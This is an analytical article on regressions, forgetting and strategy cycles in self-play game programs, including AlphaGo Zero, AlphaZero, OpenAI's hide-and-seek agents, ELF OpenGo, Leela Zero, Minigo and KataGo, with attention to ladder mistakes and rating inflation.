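The sequences that AlphaGo Zero played most often also changed during training. After 10 hours, it favoured a weak corner move. At 47 hours, it favoured the 3-3 invasion, a professional joseki in which a player enters a corner that the opponent has already started to claim. It later came to prefer a previously unknown variation.

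Even the most common sequences made up only a small share of play. The axis on the chart for the most frequent one ends at 3.5%, and the axes on three other charts end below 0.1%. With so many sequences in use, small changes in frequency could change which one was most common. AlphaGo Zero also chose each of its first 30 moves partly at random, so its openings would have varied even if the network had stopped changing.

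Silver and colleagues say that training did not suffer from the "oscillations or catastrophic forgetting" suggested in earlier research. Their evidence is a smoothly rising Elo curve from games between versions, so the statement concerns playing strength rather than openings. The openings changed, but the published charts don't show a cycle. The early corner move was weak, so dropping it was probably progress. The new variation may have been better than the 3-3 invasion, or the two may have been equally good. DeepMind could have compared them by having the same version of AlphaGo Zero start some games with each sequence.

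*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) provides better evidence that a program can settle on one of two equally good moves by chance. DeepMind had reported in 2018 that AlphaZero discovered common human openings by itself. The 2021 study compared openings across several training runs that differed only in their random starting values, using the network's policy alone, without search.

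For White's first move, an untrained network gives all 20 legal moves the same probability. After a million training steps in three runs, the spread of the policy was equivalent to choosing evenly among seven or eight moves. The policy narrowed partly because, as the network learned what the pieces are worth, sensible opening moves began to bring a real advantage over poor ones, such as moving the pawn in front of the king's bishop.

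The runs ended with different policies for the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest chess openings. After White brings out a knight and a bishop, Black's two main replies are a knight move (3...Nf6), which starts the Berlin Defence, and a one-square pawn move (3...a6). The table gives the policy's probability for each reply at the end of training.

| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
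| Knight move (3...Nf6, Berlin Defence) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn move (3...a6) | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| Bishop move (3...Bc5) | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

McGrath and colleagues do not find the split surprising, because the two main replies do not differ greatly in theory. AlphaZero is unlikely to have found something wrong with the pawn move, since the first and fourth runs trained for as long as the second and came to prefer it. Someone who saw only the second run might conclude otherwise.

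The table shows only where the runs ended, not whether any of them switched from one reply to the other. Still, the results are a reason for developers to repeat a run before explaining why a tactic faded. If the tactic fades every time, the cause is probably the game or the training method, but chance is a more likely explanation if it fades in only half the runs. Silver and colleagues charted AlphaGo Zero's openings in a single run, and DeepMind did not show whether following a teammate also faded in a second population of Capture the Flag agents.

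### Six phases of hide-and-seek

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents changed their tactics in a more orderly way. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes games between one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could grab boxes and ramps and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

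After that, the hiders received a reward of 1 at every step when all of them were out of sight, and −1 otherwise. The seekers received the opposite. The reward did not encourage agents to use the objects, but over hundreds of millions of games, the two sides developed a series of strategies and counter-strategies.

| Phase | Games played (approx.) | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | from the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
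| 2 | 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
| 3 | 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters |
| 4 | 110 million | Hiders first move the ramps far away and lock them |
| 5 | 380 million | Seekers climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride it to the shelter |
| 6 | later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building a shelter |

The hiders kept their earlier defences as they added new ones. Once they locked the ramps, the seekers could no longer use them to enter shelters directly. The seekers then found a new use for the locked ramps, and the hiders responded by locking the boxes as well. The final strategy still included the shelters of phase 2 and the locked ramps of phase 4. A cycle could have started if the seekers had lost the skill of using ramps to enter shelters. The hiders could then have stopped locking the ramps, and the seekers might eventually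 have rediscovered how to use them.

The sequence is therefore better described as progress than as a cycle. Baker and colleagues support it by measuring how far agents moved boxes and ramps, and how many they locked, in three independent runs. But they do not report matches between agents from different phases, so the final seekers may have forgotten some earlier skill. The sequence also depended on varied surroundings, and only two phases appeared when there were no walls and one agent on each side. Training with much smaller batches of data did not converge.

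Baker and colleagues warn that reward alone cannot show whether agents are all improving or have stagnated. In their game, one side's gain is the other's loss, so equal improvement leaves both rewards unchanged. Reward is similarly ambiguous during a strategy cycle, in which each side could keep regaining what it had just lost.

The hiders' reward kept falling after they learned to lock the boxes in phase 6, so someone who looked only at the reward curve would have missed the new defence. Baker and colleagues think the reward kept falling because teams of one or two hiders often did not have time to lock all the boxes.

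Elo and TrueSkill can show whether agents are getting stronger, but Baker and colleagues point out that these ratings do not show whether the improvement comes from new strategies or from better execution of old ones. Measurements of behaviour can also be ambiguous. For example, the distance a ramp moves does not show whether a seeker brought it to a shelter or a hider took it away.

They therefore also gave agents from each phase a fixed set of tests. In one, an agent watched six boxes move out of sight behind a wall to its left or right. The researchers froze the agent's network and trained a small additional layer to read from its memory how many boxes had gone each way. Phase 1 agents did extremely well, much better than those from any later phase. By contrast, agents became steadily better at finding a box, locking it and returning to where they had started, and by phase 6 their score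 was 20% higher than in phase 1.

The counting test is direct evidence that the agents had an ability early in training and largely lacked it later, even though they had learned far more complex strategies in the meantime. But the test had no opponent, so it does not show that the later agents would have lost to anyone the phase 1 agents could beat.

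## Fluctuating strength and ladder mistakes in ELF OpenGo

Facebook's ELF OpenGo has one of the fullest public records of how a Go program's strength changed over a single training run. Tian and colleagues tested it against fixed opponents, in a tournament between its own checkpoints, and on positions involving a tactic called the ladder. The program improved overall on all three tests but had setbacks that its developers could not fully explain.

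### Win rates against three fixed opponents

Eight GPUs trained the network on 1.5 million batches, or about 3 billion positions, from the 20 million self-play games. The learning rate began at 0.01. The developers stopped the system after 500,000 batches and again after 1,000,000, each time restarting it with a rate ten times lower. Facebook AI Research (2019) released the games and 1,500 saved networks, so outsiders can repeat most of the measurements.

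The fixed opponents were three versions of an earlier ELF OpenGo network, called the prototype. One played like an advanced amateur and another like a typical professional. The third, the finished prototype, had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. (Facebook changed the code while training the prototype and cannot reproduce it, but a frozen network is a good yardstick however it was made.)

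The new network's win rates rose against all three. It was winning about half its games against the finished prototype after about a million batches, and 60% by the end. But the win rates swung widely during training. Tian and colleagues were surprised that lowering the learning rate did not reduce these swings. After two cuts to the rate, each update should be roughly a hundredth of its original size, so neighbouring checkpoints should play much more alike.

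Chance could account for some of the swings. Tian and colleagues do not say how many games they played for each point on the curve. With 100 games, a win rate near 50% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Cutting the learning rate does not reduce this uncertainty, which would explain why the cuts made no difference.

Chance is a less convincing explanation for the swings against the weaker prototypes. A fall of 100 Elo points lowers a 50% win rate to 36%, but a 95% win rate only to 91%. A wide swing against an opponent the network usually beat would therefore mean a large change in strength. A dip against all three opponents at the same checkpoint would be good evidence of a regression, but the developers do not discuss whether the dips coincided.

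The choice of the final network also suggests that strength did not rise steadily. The developers compared checkpoints with one another and picked one from batch 1,290,000, which they rate about 150 Elo points above the prototype. That implies a win rate of 70% against the prototype, compared with 60% at the end of the run. The network may therefore have lost some strength in the last 210,000 batches. But if the developers rated the chosen checkpoint on the same games they used to choose it, some of its lead was probably luck.

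ELF OpenGo had no acceptance test, though one might have reduced the swings in strength. Tian and colleagues trained two small networks for 12 hours, one with AlphaGo Zero's procedure, including the test, and one with AlphaZero's. The AlphaZero version won 100 games to 0. The researchers had expected it to win because AlphaZero's procedure spends less time waiting and so produces games faster. The comparison doesn't show whether the test would have made a long run steadier.

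Averaging the parameters of several recent snapshots may also reduce such swings. Wu does this in KataGo but reports no run without it.

### A loss of skill that self-play Elo missed

For the tournament, Tian and colleagues took a checkpoint every 50,000 batches, about 30 in all, and played each against every other. They then applied Nash averaging, which rates each checkpoint against the hardest mixture of the others. The ratings showed losses of skill, particularly between batches 300,000 and 400,000. Self-play Elo rose mostly steadily and did not reflect these losses. The learning rate was still at its original value during that interval, so the later cuts to it cannot have caused the drop.

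The mixture probably consisted of late networks, since win rates against the prototype were still rising late in the run. If so, the drop means that the network scored worse against these strong opponents at batch 400,000 than at 300,000, which is a regression but not necessarily forgetting.

Suppose the checkpoint from batch 300,000 won 20% of its games against the late networks, and the checkpoint from batch 400,000 won only 10% against them but beat the first checkpoint 55% of the time. From the first checkpoint to the second, self-play Elo would rise by 35 points, while the Nash rating would fall by the equivalent of 141. Yet the second checkpoint would not have lost the ability to beat any opponent, because the late networks beat both checkpoints easily. The three would not form an intransitive triple either, since the second checkpoint beats the first and the late networks beat both.

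The developers sampled one checkpoint every 50,000 batches, so the interval contains only three, at its start, midpoint and end. Because strength fluctuated so much, they may have sampled a low point. Facebook saved a network every 1,000 batches, so playing the roughly 100 networks from this interval against a few networks from late in training would show whether the loss lasted.

The network's predictions matched about 46% of professional players' moves by batch 125,000. The match rate then levelled off while playing strength continued to rise, so tracking it would not have revealed the loss.

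### How a ladder works

In Go, players take turns placing stones on the points of a 19×19 grid. A player captures an opponent's stone, or a group of connected stones, by filling the last empty point next to it.

A ladder begins when a stone has only one empty neighbouring point. If its owner extends by playing there, the resulting group has two. The attacker fills one, and the owner has to extend again. The two players' stones zigzag diagonally across the board until they reach the edge, where the group runs out of room and the attacker captures all of it.

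The group escapes if the defender already has a stone in the ladder's path, known as a ladder breaker, because reaching it gives the group extra empty points. The attacker has then played many stones that are full of weaknesses. Both players therefore need to know the outcome before they start, and it can depend on a single stone on the far side of the board.

Beginners learn to trace a ladder's diagonal by eye. A program that looks ahead move by move has to read about 60 moves to work out a ladder across the whole board, according to *How LZ reads out ladders*, a series of forum posts by the amateur player xela.

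### Mistakes that fell, rose and fell again

The prototype was weak at ladders even when it searched about 80,000 simulated lines per move. In its games against professionals, its estimated chance of winning sometimes dropped suddenly, which Tian and colleagues attribute to weaknesses such as ladders. The professionals could not keep the advantage they gained.

To track this weakness, the developers collected 100 games with ladders from an online server where the prototype had played. They took the decisive position from each game and added rotated and mirrored copies, making eight versions of each. They then measured how often the network made a ladder mistake at different stages of training.

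The rate of ladder mistakes fluctuated considerably. It generally fell while the learning rate was constant, rose after the learning rate was cut, and then fell again. Searching 6,400 lines per move instead of 1,600 usually reduced mistakes, but some remained late in training.

Tian and colleagues do not explain why a smaller learning rate would harm ladder play. The restarts might have caused the harm instead, since training was restarted each time the learning rate was cut. Training can begin when the replay buffer is only 2% full, with 200 games in each of its 50 queues. The developers warn that networks quickly overfit when training begins with too few games. They do not say whether the old games stayed in the buffer after a restart. An empty buffer would have taken about 38,000 batches to refill. Restarting without changing the learning rate would have separated the two possible causes.

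Tests of Leela Zero, whose networks use the same basic design, suggest another possible explanation. xela gave seven Leela Zero networks a position where a ladder breaker made it a mistake to start a ladder, and each network searched 2,000 lines.

| Network (oldest first) | Blocks | Policy probability of the mistake | Lines spent on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 29% | 239 |
| 57 | 5 | 57% | 494 |
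| 91 | 6 | 54% | 494 |
| 116 | 10 | 47% | 1,852 |
| 157 | 15 | 93% | 1,983 |
| 173 | 20 | 82% | 1,943 |
| 258 | 40 | 3% | 4 |

The three oldest networks avoided the mistake, the next three made it, and the largest rejected it almost immediately. Network 57, for example, searched the ladder to the end, where it failed. Network 116 followed the ladder for only a few steps, estimated the attacker's chance of winning at 79%, and used the rest of its search on other lines. xela concludes that the middle networks' policies were sharp enough to cut the search short but too inaccurate to give the right answer.

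The same thing could have happened in ELF OpenGo if each learning-rate cut made its policy sharper before its judgement of ladders had improved to match. This is only a conjecture, since ELF OpenGo's network stayed the same size and xela tested only one broken ladder. Comparing the policy's probabilities on the 100 ladder positions before and after a cut would test it.

### Why a convolutional network struggles

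ELF OpenGo's network is convolutional. Each layer calculates new values for every point on the board from the values at that point and its eight neighbours, so information can move only one point per layer, or two per block, since each block has two layers. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, a 6-block network has too few layers to combine information from the whole board. But ELF OpenGo has 20 blocks, so information can travel 40 points, more than enough to cross a 19×19 board.

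Tian and colleagues suspect a different problem, that convolutional networks lack the right inductive bias for ladders. A network's inductive bias is the set of patterns that its design makes easy to learn. Convolution is good at local shapes that can appear anywhere on the board. Reading a ladder means repeating one simple step as many times as needed, but each layer of the network has its own parameters, so what the network learns about a five-step ladder does not automatically apply to a fifteen-step one. Facebook AI Research says the network learns ladders by brute force, probably needing extra training for each extra length.

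Tree search only partly makes up for this. Facebook AI Research points out that a search may give every correct move a high probability and still be unlikely to get a long sequence right. At 90% per move, the chance of 30 correct moves in a row is about 4%. This calculation exaggerates the difficulty, because the search returns to moves that have worked well instead of sampling each line independently. But each simulated line usually adds only one new position to the tree, so the search needs dozens of lines to read one long ladder. If the same ladder comes up after a different sequence of moves, the search generally has to work it out again.

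ELF OpenGo's developers did not test their explanation by training a different kind of network. The best evidence on what a convolutional network learns about ladders comes from *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023), which studied Leela Zero's 40-block network without search. Du made 50 pairs of positions that differed only in whether there was a ladder breaker. On average, the policy gave continuing the ladder a probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one.

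Du then ran the network on a board without a breaker, but replaced some of its internal values with those from the matching board with a breaker. The network has 256 channels, each holding one value for every point on the board. Replacing a single channel in the first five blocks moved the policy about 80% of the way to its output for the board with the breaker, measured in log-probability.

One channel carried most of the information about the breaker, so this network had clearly not just memorised whole positions. But it had not learned a fully general rule, since it used separate mechanisms for ladders running in different directions and judged ladders much less well if they were unusually short or long at the start. Du thinks long ladders are difficult because players almost never play them out, so few appear in the training games. This supports a weaker version of the explanation by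 Tian and colleagues, in which the network's design and a shortage of examples both contribute.

### Too little variety in the games

After the main run, Tian and colleagues lowered the learning rate once more, to 0.00001, and continued training to 2 million batches. The network hardly improved, and its strength began to swing widely. They suggest that the self-play games may have become too similar, either because the network had reached its limit or because it was changing so slowly that nearly identical networks played all the games. They add that a lower learning rate may require a larger replay buffer.

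The suggestion is plausible because the buffer covered only about the last 38 checkpoints, which would differ very little at such a low learning rate. But if the networks were nearly identical, it is hard to see why their strength varied so much. Either very small parameter changes had large effects, or many of the swings were measurement error. A lack of variety caused by tiny updates also cannot explain the swings in the main run, which were already present at the highest learning rate.

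The developers tested neither the explanation nor the remedy. They could have repeated the extra run with a buffer of several million games. Measuring how much the games differed from one another at each learning rate would have taken less computation, and outsiders could still do this for the games from the main run.

Evidence of too little variety was clearer near the start of training. The network overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned too early and the buffer filled with similar games. Tian and colleagues say this could have led to a feedback loop and overfitting. ELF OpenGo prevents this by sampling equal numbers of games won by Black and by White. The network's error in predicting results had dropped sharply, then rose and levelled off, which they interpret as a return to healthy variety. They report no training run without the balancing.

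The ratio of games to training batches matters for a similar reason. ELF OpenGo's workers produced about 13 games per batch, compared with 30 for AlphaZero and 7 for AlphaGo Zero. When the ratio fell well below 10, training suffered, probably because of severe overfitting. The developers therefore did not add more training machines, which would have used up the games faster.

If a game has 200 moves, 13 games provide 2,600 new positions for every batch of 2,048, so training uses each position about 0.8 times on average. At five games per batch, it would use each about twice. AlphaGo Zero's figure works out to about 1.5 uses per position, and it trained successfully, so 10 games per batch is not a general minimum. Tian and colleagues publish no curves from runs with a low ratio of games to batches, so the size of the effect is unknown.

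### Stale averages and a misweighted loss

The developers also found two technical faults. One involved batch normalisation, which keeps the values inside a network in a steady range by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the current batch, but when the network plays, it uses stored averages from earlier batches. These averages can go out of date because training keeps changing the network. For example, if the true mean has risen from 0.8 to 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.5, a stored mean of 0.8 makes every normalised value too high by 0.4.

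Tian and colleagues found that the stored averages were often stale and that this weakened play. They changed the program to recalculate the averages from 50 batches after every 1,000 batches of training. Performance during training became noticeably better and more consistent.

A checkpoint with stale averages would lose matches even if training had not damaged its learned parameters. This would look like a regression, but recalculating the averages would fix it without further training. The main run presumably included this correction, and if so, stale averages cannot explain its swings. However, the developers do not say when they introduced the correction.

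The other fault was in the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. The developers accidentally multiplied its policy term by 1/362 (Go has 362 possible moves, counting a pass). The value improved much faster than the policy, and the program's progress became extremely slow once it reached roughly the level of a strong amateur.

The program did not get weaker, so this was a plateau rather than a regression. Tian and colleagues conclude that tree search with only a value estimate has a fairly low limit in Go. The accident is weak evidence for this because the policy was still learning, though much more slowly.

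### Is any of this a strategy cycle?

The ladder results come closest to showing forgetting or a strategy cycle, because the network lost some of its skill at ladders and later regained it. But the test used fixed positions without an opponent, so it cannot establish either.

Self-play could produce a real cycle in ladder play. Once both sides avoid bad ladders, these disappear from the training games, and the network may gradually lose the ability to judge them. A later version might then start a bad ladder and succeed because its opponent can no longer respond correctly. As bad ladders became common again, the network would relearn the defence.

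The timing counts against this explanation, because mistakes rose after the developers cut the learning rate, and a cycle driven by opponents would not be expected to follow their schedule. Counting failed ladders in the 20 million released games would test the explanation more directly. In a cycle, failed ladders should become rare before the mistake rate rises and common again before it falls.

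The swings in win rate and the drop in the Nash ratings are even weaker evidence of a cycle, because they include no information about how the network played. At least some of the declines were probably real regressions. But the network ended up much stronger against all three fixed opponents, which could not have happened if it had only cycled through the same strategies.

### Did later programs master ladders?

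After Facebook released the final network, a forum user tested it on a position where the prototype had made a mistake against a professional. In the thread *Elf OpenGo paper released* (2019), the user reports that the final network briefly ranked the same mistake as the best move during its search, but avoided it after a few thousand simulated lines. This test covered only one position, and the final network still made ladder mistakes in the developers' own test.

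Larger networks helped Leela Zero but did not remove the problem. Another user in xela's thread found that a 40-block network overlooked a ladder breaker in a later position. Only three of its 1.3 million simulated lines included the escape. A 15-block KataGo network handled the same position in 252 lines.

KataGo has an advantage here because its network does not need to work out every ladder for itself. A conventional routine does this and gives the network the results as extra inputs. Wu lists four such inputs. Three mark the stones that a ladder could capture now, or could have captured one or two turns ago, and the fourth marks moves that would capture the opponent's stones in a ladder.

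In a two-day test, removing all of KataGo's Go-specific inputs, along with two small rules about passing, lowered its rating from 1,329 to 1,168. The full version reached 1,168 in about two-thirds of the training time. Wu did not remove the ladder inputs alone or publish a test of ladder positions, so it is unclear how much those inputs contributed.

The inputs do not prevent every mistake. The forum thread *KataGo Ladder Blindness* (sunshower, 2021) describes a position in which KataGo's highest-rated 40-block network of the time chose a losing move after more than 500,000 simulated lines. The move relied on a ladder that would arise a few moves later and fail. As also happened with Leela Zero, an older, weaker network handled the position correctly, in this case the last one from KataGo's previous training run. A reply in the thread attributes the mistake to misreading a deep ladder-breaking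 tactic, not to a blind spot for ladders in general.

A different network design gives better evidence about the cause. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares a network of ten convolutional blocks with one in which three of the ten are transformer blocks. A transformer block can relate any two points on the board without passing information through the points between them. Both networks learned from the same million games by strong human players.

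The researchers then froze each network and trained a small extra part to predict from its internal values whether a stone would escape from a ladder. On 166,500 test positions, it was correct 59% of the time with the convolutional network and 80% with the mixed one. (Uncertain predictions counted as wrong, so 50% is not the score to expect from guessing.)

Both networks trained on the same games, so this result supports Tian and colleagues' view that the design of convolutional networks is part of the problem. But 80% is far from mastery, and the test measured the networks' internal representations rather than how well they played ladders with search. The networks also did not learn by self-play, so the result does not show whether transformer blocks would have prevented the rises in ELF OpenGo's mistake rate.

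KataGo adopted transformers in 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells game analysis, reports that they play better and misread complicated fights less often with the same number of simulated lines. It gives no separate results for ladders.

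## Regressions in Leela Zero, Minigo and KataGo

Leela Zero, Minigo and KataGo share ELF OpenGo's basic design, but their developers kept changing settings during training. The developers and users also discussed setbacks in public as they happened. Leela Zero's setbacks were mostly pauses in progress. Minigo got weaker several times, usually because of faults in its own code or settings. KataGo kept getting stronger, but self-play left it with weaknesses that outsiders had to point out.

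### How volunteers trained Leela Zero

Leela Zero's README estimates that repeating AlphaGo Zero's training on ordinary hardware would take about 1,700 years, so the project spread the work among volunteers. Each ran a program that played games in the background and uploaded every finished game to a central server. According to a copy of Leela Zero's FAQ, the developer expected 10 to 100 people and got 600. Even so, the project began with a small network, because one with 20 blocks would have needed 13 times as much computation and was likely to learn more slowly at first.

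The supply of games rose and fell with the number of volunteers. In the forum thread *Leela Zero + AutoGTP for Windows released*, a user counted 288 machines, down from about 500 earlier, producing about 57,000 games a day. ELF OpenGo's 2,000 GPUs produced over 20 times as many games.

Leela Zero's server adopted a new network only if a match gave 95% confidence that it could beat the current one at least 55% of the time. Many candidates failed. The project's FAQ has an entry on why the network doesn't get stronger every time. The answer given is that AlphaZero's strength also went up and down, and that patience is needed. Some of the failed candidates were probably regressions, weaker than the network they challenged, but the volunteers' machines kept using the old network.

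### Stalls, and help from ELF OpenGo

An early complaint that Leela Zero had stalled was premature. In *Leela Zero Stuck* (2018), a user wrote that the program had not improved since the start of 2018 and wondered whether AlphaZero was more complicated than the developer had imagined. A reply on 3 January, at most three days into the stall, reported a new network about 200 Elo points stronger in self-play.

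In May 2018, Facebook (2018) reported that its ELF OpenGo program had beaten Leela Zero by 198 games to 2. It had first announced a score of 200–0, but then found that Leela Zero had been playing with less time, and repeated the match with 50 seconds per move for each side. Facebook also released the network, so volunteers could load it into Leela Zero's own program. Run that way, it won 93% of games against Leela Zero's network 132, according to a post in *LZ's progression* (2018).

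The project began mixing ELF OpenGo's games into its training data. Within days, network 136 was 150 points above network 132 in self-play, and another user confirmed in *LZ's progression* that a sharp upturn in the rating graph, at about 10,800, came from the ELF games. (Minigo's developers date the mixing later, after network 157, but the jump that volunteers saw right after network 132 suggests that they were mistaken.)

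The volunteers' explanation is plausible, since a program should improve quickly when it can learn from the games of a much stronger player. But Leela Zero's networks were also growing, from 10 blocks at network 116 to 40 at network 205, and nobody trained a second version without the ELF games for comparison.

Progress seemed to slow again around network 191, though this was a plateau rather than a regression. A user started a thread called *so basically leela zero has made 0 progress in the last 4mo*, and one reply guessed that self-play teaches local fighting well but takes too long to teach large-scale strategy, such as openings, so even Leela Zero needed ELF games to make reasonable progress. ELF OpenGo is a counterexample, because it had learned from self-play alone. It had far more computing power, which may be all that Leela Zero lacked.

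### How much the rating overstated progress

Leela Zero's public rating was a self-play Elo that started at zero for random play and added up each adopted network's result against its predecessor. ELF OpenGo's public networks give a rough outside measure of its progress. The first ELF network won 93% of its games against network 132, which puts it about 449 points higher. A later version, v1, won 33.5% against network 200 in a match with equal search reported in *Elf OpenGo paper released*, which puts v1 about 119 points lower. Leela Zero therefore gained roughly 570 points between networks 132 and 200 if the two ELF versions were equally strong, and more if v1 was stronger.

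The self-play rating rose much more. It was about 10,800 when the ELF games arrived and had already reached 12,000 by July 2018, months before network 200. That month chut asked what such a number meant, in *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?* If the two ELF versions were equally strong, the rating overstated the gain at least twofold. If network 200 was also near 13,400, a figure a user gives in *Leela Zero progress thread*, the rating overstated it more than fourfold. That would fit the reply chut received from a user who thought the scale was inflated "at least a few times". The rating could have been accurate only if v1 was over 600 points stronger than the first ELF version.

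The estimate also depends on a single outside program, ELF, whose games Leela Zero had trained on. Leela Zero may therefore have improved more against ELF than against other programs, in which case the rating was even more inflated than these figures suggest. By the time the project's website showed a rating of 15,000, users in *How strong is leela zero actually?* were warning newcomers that the number was not anchored to anything outside the project. The Chinese text of Leela Zero's FAQ says that its Elo may not be very accurate, but that the matches can still show which of two networks is stronger.

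Volunteers could have tested for forgetting without any outside program, by playing new networks against old ones. A user in *LZ's progression* calculated that if each of ten successive networks beat its predecessor 60% of the time, the tenth should win 98.3% of its games against the network the first one replaced. A much lower result would reveal inflation, and losing the match would mean forgetting. No published match seems to show an adopted network losing to an older one. The promotion matches would not have revealed such a loss, because they compared each candidate only with the current network.

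Leela Zero eventually caught up with its teacher. *LZ's progression* reports a match at equal time in which network 213 lost to a still later ELF network, v2, by 19 games to 18. With so few games, the true win rate could be about 16 percentage points higher or lower.

### Fourteen runs of Minigo

Minigo's developers had much more computing power, from Google's cloud service, so they could start over. In their public log, *Results*, they describe 14 main attempts to reproduce AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, the first in November 2017.

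| Run | Main fault or change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First (9×9 board) | Batch normalisation entirely wrong | Improved quickly anyway |
| Second (19×19 from here, except the fourth) | Batch normalisation wrong again; learning-rate schedule off by a factor of ten | Levelled off; weak at ladders |
| Third | Bug in new code for handling training data | Learned from what was effectively noise |
| Fourth (9×9) | Better monitoring | Professional strength in about a week |
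| v5 | Learning rate cut; overfitting | Improved sharply, then lost almost all the gain |
| v7a | 5% of games played without resigning | Improved, stalled and fell back |
| v7 | 20% played without resigning | Levelled off after learning-rate cuts |
| v9 | Far more computing power; rotated boards left out of early training | Beat professionals but not Leela Zero |
| v10 | 10% played without resigning; longer at the middle learning rate | Beat v9; neighbouring networks varied widely |
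| v11 | Untried moves valued at zero | Unstable; stopped after three days |
| v12 | Fewer positions searched at once | Slightly stronger, within normal variation |
| v13 | Started from professional games | Strong start, lower peak than v10 or v12 |
| v14 | Untried moves counted as losses from about network 280 | Large gain; read ladders |
| v15 | Same rule from the start | Slightly stronger than v14 |

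The third run shows how developers can recognise a data fault. The network's error in predicting results fell far below the level the developers expected from DeepMind's paper, which looked like progress. But the network gave wildly different estimates for the same board when they rotated or reflected it. Since rotating a Go board cannot change who is winning, the network must have been memorising positions. The developers then found a major bug in their rewritten data code and stopped the run.

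The regression in v5 is better documented but less well explained. Shortly after a cut in the learning rate, the network's error on self-play games, its error on a fixed set of professional games, and its rating in matches between checkpoints all improved dramatically, then reverted almost completely. Eventually the network predicted the results of held-out self-play games worse than chance. The developers suspected poor shuffling, too high a learning rate, or too few new games for each network. They spent the second half of the run changing settings to identify the cause, but did not succeed.

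A strategy cycle could have lowered the match ratings, but it probably wouldn't make the network predict held-out games worse than chance while fitting its training games well, because the held-out games came from the same self-play process. Overfitting, whatever its cause, explains both the lower ratings and the poor predictions.

### Games played to the end

After the next regression, the team suspected its rule for resigning. Go programs resign hopeless games to save computing time, but Minigo played a small share of games to the end to check whether it was resigning too early. The developers called these calibration games and also used them to keep the network from forgetting how to play the endgame. The games had a third purpose, which was to prevent a feedback loop. A network that underestimated its chances might resign too soon, train on those games as losses, and then resign even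 sooner.

In v7a, 5% of games were calibration games. Progress was strong at first, then stalled and reversed, much as in v5. The team also found an engine bug, but it had affected fewer than one game in 10,000. They restarted from network 173 of v5, also v7a's starting point, and raised the share of calibration games to 20%. This time the ratings levelled off after cuts in the learning rate, and the log records no comparable fall. That fits the diagnosis, but the developers did not test the network's endgame play before and after, so it is unclear whether it had forgotten anything.

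By v10, Minigo's developers thought 20% was too high a share for calibration games, which continued past the point where a player would normally have resigned. These games sometimes ran two or three times as long as the others. Minigo drew four positions from every game, so 20% of its training positions came from calibration games. In a game of twice the normal length, about half the positions come after the normal resignation point. If all calibration games were that long, about 10% of the training data would have come from games that were already decided. Lowering the share of calibration games to 10% would halve this.

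A colleague had found that reversing the results of 5% of training positions badly harmed the value estimate, and the developers used this as a guide to how much bad data the network could tolerate. The comparison is doubtful because a position from late in a decided game still has the correct result, so the network learns little from it but does not learn something false, as it would from a reversed result.

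The best v10 networks beat the best v9 networks convincingly. But v10 had several other changes, including a longer period at the middle learning rate, and the team said it could not tell which had helped. Strength varied greatly from one network to the next, and the variation seemed to grow during the run, as it did in ELF OpenGo's extended training. The developers wondered whether larger batches or more games per network were responsible.

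Minigo's openings also changed, both within runs and between them. Almost every network of the second run preferred to open on the 3-3 point near a corner. In v10, the program came to favour one way of approaching an opponent's corner stone, and by the end of the run it opened on the 3-4 point as Black. In v12, it went straight to the 3-4 point and rarely tried the approach move. The log contains no counts of openings, so these reports are weak evidence even that a tactic faded.

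### Untried moves and a doubtful rating

The most successful change concerned a small detail of tree search, the provisional value it gives a move it has not tried. Minigo had used the value of the current position, but in v11 the developers tried zero because DeepMind's paper seemed to call for it.

Suppose a position is worth +0.2 to Black and −0.2 to White. If untried moves start at zero, they look better to White than the moves White has already examined, so White's search spreads across every legal move, while Black's search concentrates on a few moves because the untried ones look worse. Once one side started winning more than half the self-play games, this difference handicapped the other side further, and the rate of mistaken resignations fluctuated uncontrollably. The network still got better at predicting professional games, but more slowly than before.

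During v14, the team learned from a Leela Chess Zero forum that AlphaGo Zero had counted untried moves as losses. After they made the same change, the search followed one line deeply before trying another, and Minigo became much stronger and read ladders consistently for the first time. Because the switch came in the middle of a run, it gives better evidence of the rule's effect than v10, where many things changed at once. But some of the gain may have been immediate, since the rule also changes how an already trained network plays.

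The developers were at first unsure whether v14 was really stronger than v12 or was "just bullying v12 around" by reading ladders that v12 could not. They concluded that it was stronger after it also did well against outside programs, including Leela Zero's network 157. This episode is the closest the log comes to reporting intransitive ratings, but the developers do not name a third program that beat v14 and lost to v12, which would be needed to complete a cycle.

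The rating matches may have exaggerated the difference. The developers later wanted each network to play with the search rule used in its training, which suggests that v12 had been playing v14 with a different rule.

From v7 on, the system tended to pair networks with similar ratings from very different times in training, and the developers noticed that such pairs played in very different styles. These games might have revealed a strategy cycle, in which an old style begins to win again, but the developers mention no such case. Their case study, *Minigo* (2019), reports that the program could play evenly against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo after ten days of training on 800 TPUs.

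### Positions that KataGo did not learn from self-play

KataGo's main public run began in November 2020, continuing from the end of an earlier private run. By the project's count, 1,376 people have contributed more than 92 million games. According to KataGo's training history, the program wins more than 80% or 90% of its games against various older benchmark opponents, even with much less computing power.

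That strength does not extend to every position. A self-play program learns little about positions it never reaches, and misjudging them may lead it to keep avoiding them. Wu's remedy was to start some self-play games from chosen positions. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes an early example, extra training on one famous problem from the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, an 18th-century Japanese collection. The training also halved the window of past games it used, so that games from the problem would fill the data sooner. The post calls the work informal and says that repeating it with better controls would be useful for comparing methods.

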